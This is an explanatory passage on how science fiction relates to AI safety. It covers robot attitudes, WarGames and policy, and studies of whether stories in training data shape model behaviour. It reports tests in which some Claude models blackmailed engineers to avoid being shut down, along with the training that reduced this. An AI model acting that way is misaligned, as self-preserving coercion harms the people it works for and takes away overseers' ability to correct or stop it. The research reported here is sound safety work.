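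Barthelmess and Furbach attribute Western fear of robots to the biblical ban on acting like God and to the upheaval of the Industrial Revolution. They contrast this with Japan, where the robot boy Astro Boy is a national hero. But they also report experiments with Japanese and American university staff that found no difference in attitudes. They suggest that the participants' education may have hidden a difference, but the contrast may also be weaker than is commonly believed.

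In one well-documented case, a film influenced policy. In June 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. According to Fred Kaplan's history *Dark Territory* (2016), the film prompted Reagan to ask his top general whether this could really happen, and a week later he heard that the problem was much worse than he thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

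### Can stories change how AI models behave?

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, including science fiction. Some researchers suspect that stories about treacherous machines might teach a model how an AI is supposed to behave.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI in training text affect how a model behaves. They trained small models from scratch, some on ordinary web text and others with added text about AI behaving badly or well, then asked each model to choose between a safe and an unsafe action in thousands of scenarios. On topics the added text covered, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the unsafe action 45% of the time. The figure rose to 51% when about 1% of the training text described AI behaving badly, and fell to 9% when the same share described AI behaving well.

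The harmful effect was weak. Random guessing between the two options would give 50%, and the added texts made no difference on questions about other topics. After developers then trained the models to be helpful and safe, the model trained on extra accounts of bad AI chose unsafe actions less often than the ordinary one. However, bad examples added near the end of the first stage of training had a lasting effect. The benefit of good examples was larger and, in the main experiment, lasted through the later training. The material included imitation research papers and news articles as well as fiction.

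Anthropic has investigated a case in which stories may have influenced a commercial model's behaviour. In tests set in invented companies, some Claude models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) mainly blame gaps in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and hardly covered tool use. They think Claude therefore treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations it had "most likely" learned from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

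The researchers then trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles and on new stories about admirable AIs, which together cut the blackmail rate in tests from 65% to 19%. Training on examples in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma worked better still, bringing the rate of misconduct across three such tests close to zero. Silicon Canals rightly cautions that these results don't isolate science fiction as the cause of the blackmail. Training on stories can reduce blackmail even if stories did not cause it.

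The kind of character in a model's training stories may influence the model more than the number of villains does. *Story Imprinting*, a September 2026 study, found that models trained on stories about people tended to develop an assistant persona with the traits of the characters it resembled. In one experiment, the assistant picked up a dislike of spreadsheets that a helpful character suggested through body language but never put into words. If this also holds for stories about machines, a polite robot servant with a hidden grudge could influence an assistant more than a Terminator would.

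*The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that stories of people helping each other dominate the training text. It cites an experiment in which models played characters less convincingly the more villainous the characters were. The researchers who ran the experiment attribute the result to safety training, and nobody has yet separated the two explanations. If the paper is right about the training text, removing stories of robot uprisings would change little, and a developer would do better to add good examples.

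### Distraction or preparation?

The argument that fiction distracts people rests partly on their limited attention. A legislator with one afternoon for robot safety could spend it on rebellious humanoids or on the lack of accident data, and only the humanoids would make a good headline. Stories can also give false reassurance. People who think a machine must hate humanity to be dangerous may assume that a product without feelings is safe, but software without feelings contributed to two fatal 737 MAX crashes. Because films about robot uprisings rarely show an ordinary safeguard at work, they give the public little reason to ask whether an employer has tested one.

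Stories do let people think about an accident before it has happened, which accident records cannot do. Čapek imagined a failure spreading through mass-produced machines decades before any factory had a robot. A safety team could use *2001* as it uses the guide words in a HAZOP study, to ask what its own system would do if two orders conflicted. Sermanet and colleagues found that rules derived from science fiction did well on a benchmark built mostly from real images and hospital injury reports. They acknowledge, though, that writers favour situations that people will pay to see.

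The two effects can occur together, as in California's SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control, a danger many people first encountered in films, but seems to leave out plain errors. The drafters may have had other reasons for both choices, and no study has traced either one to a film.
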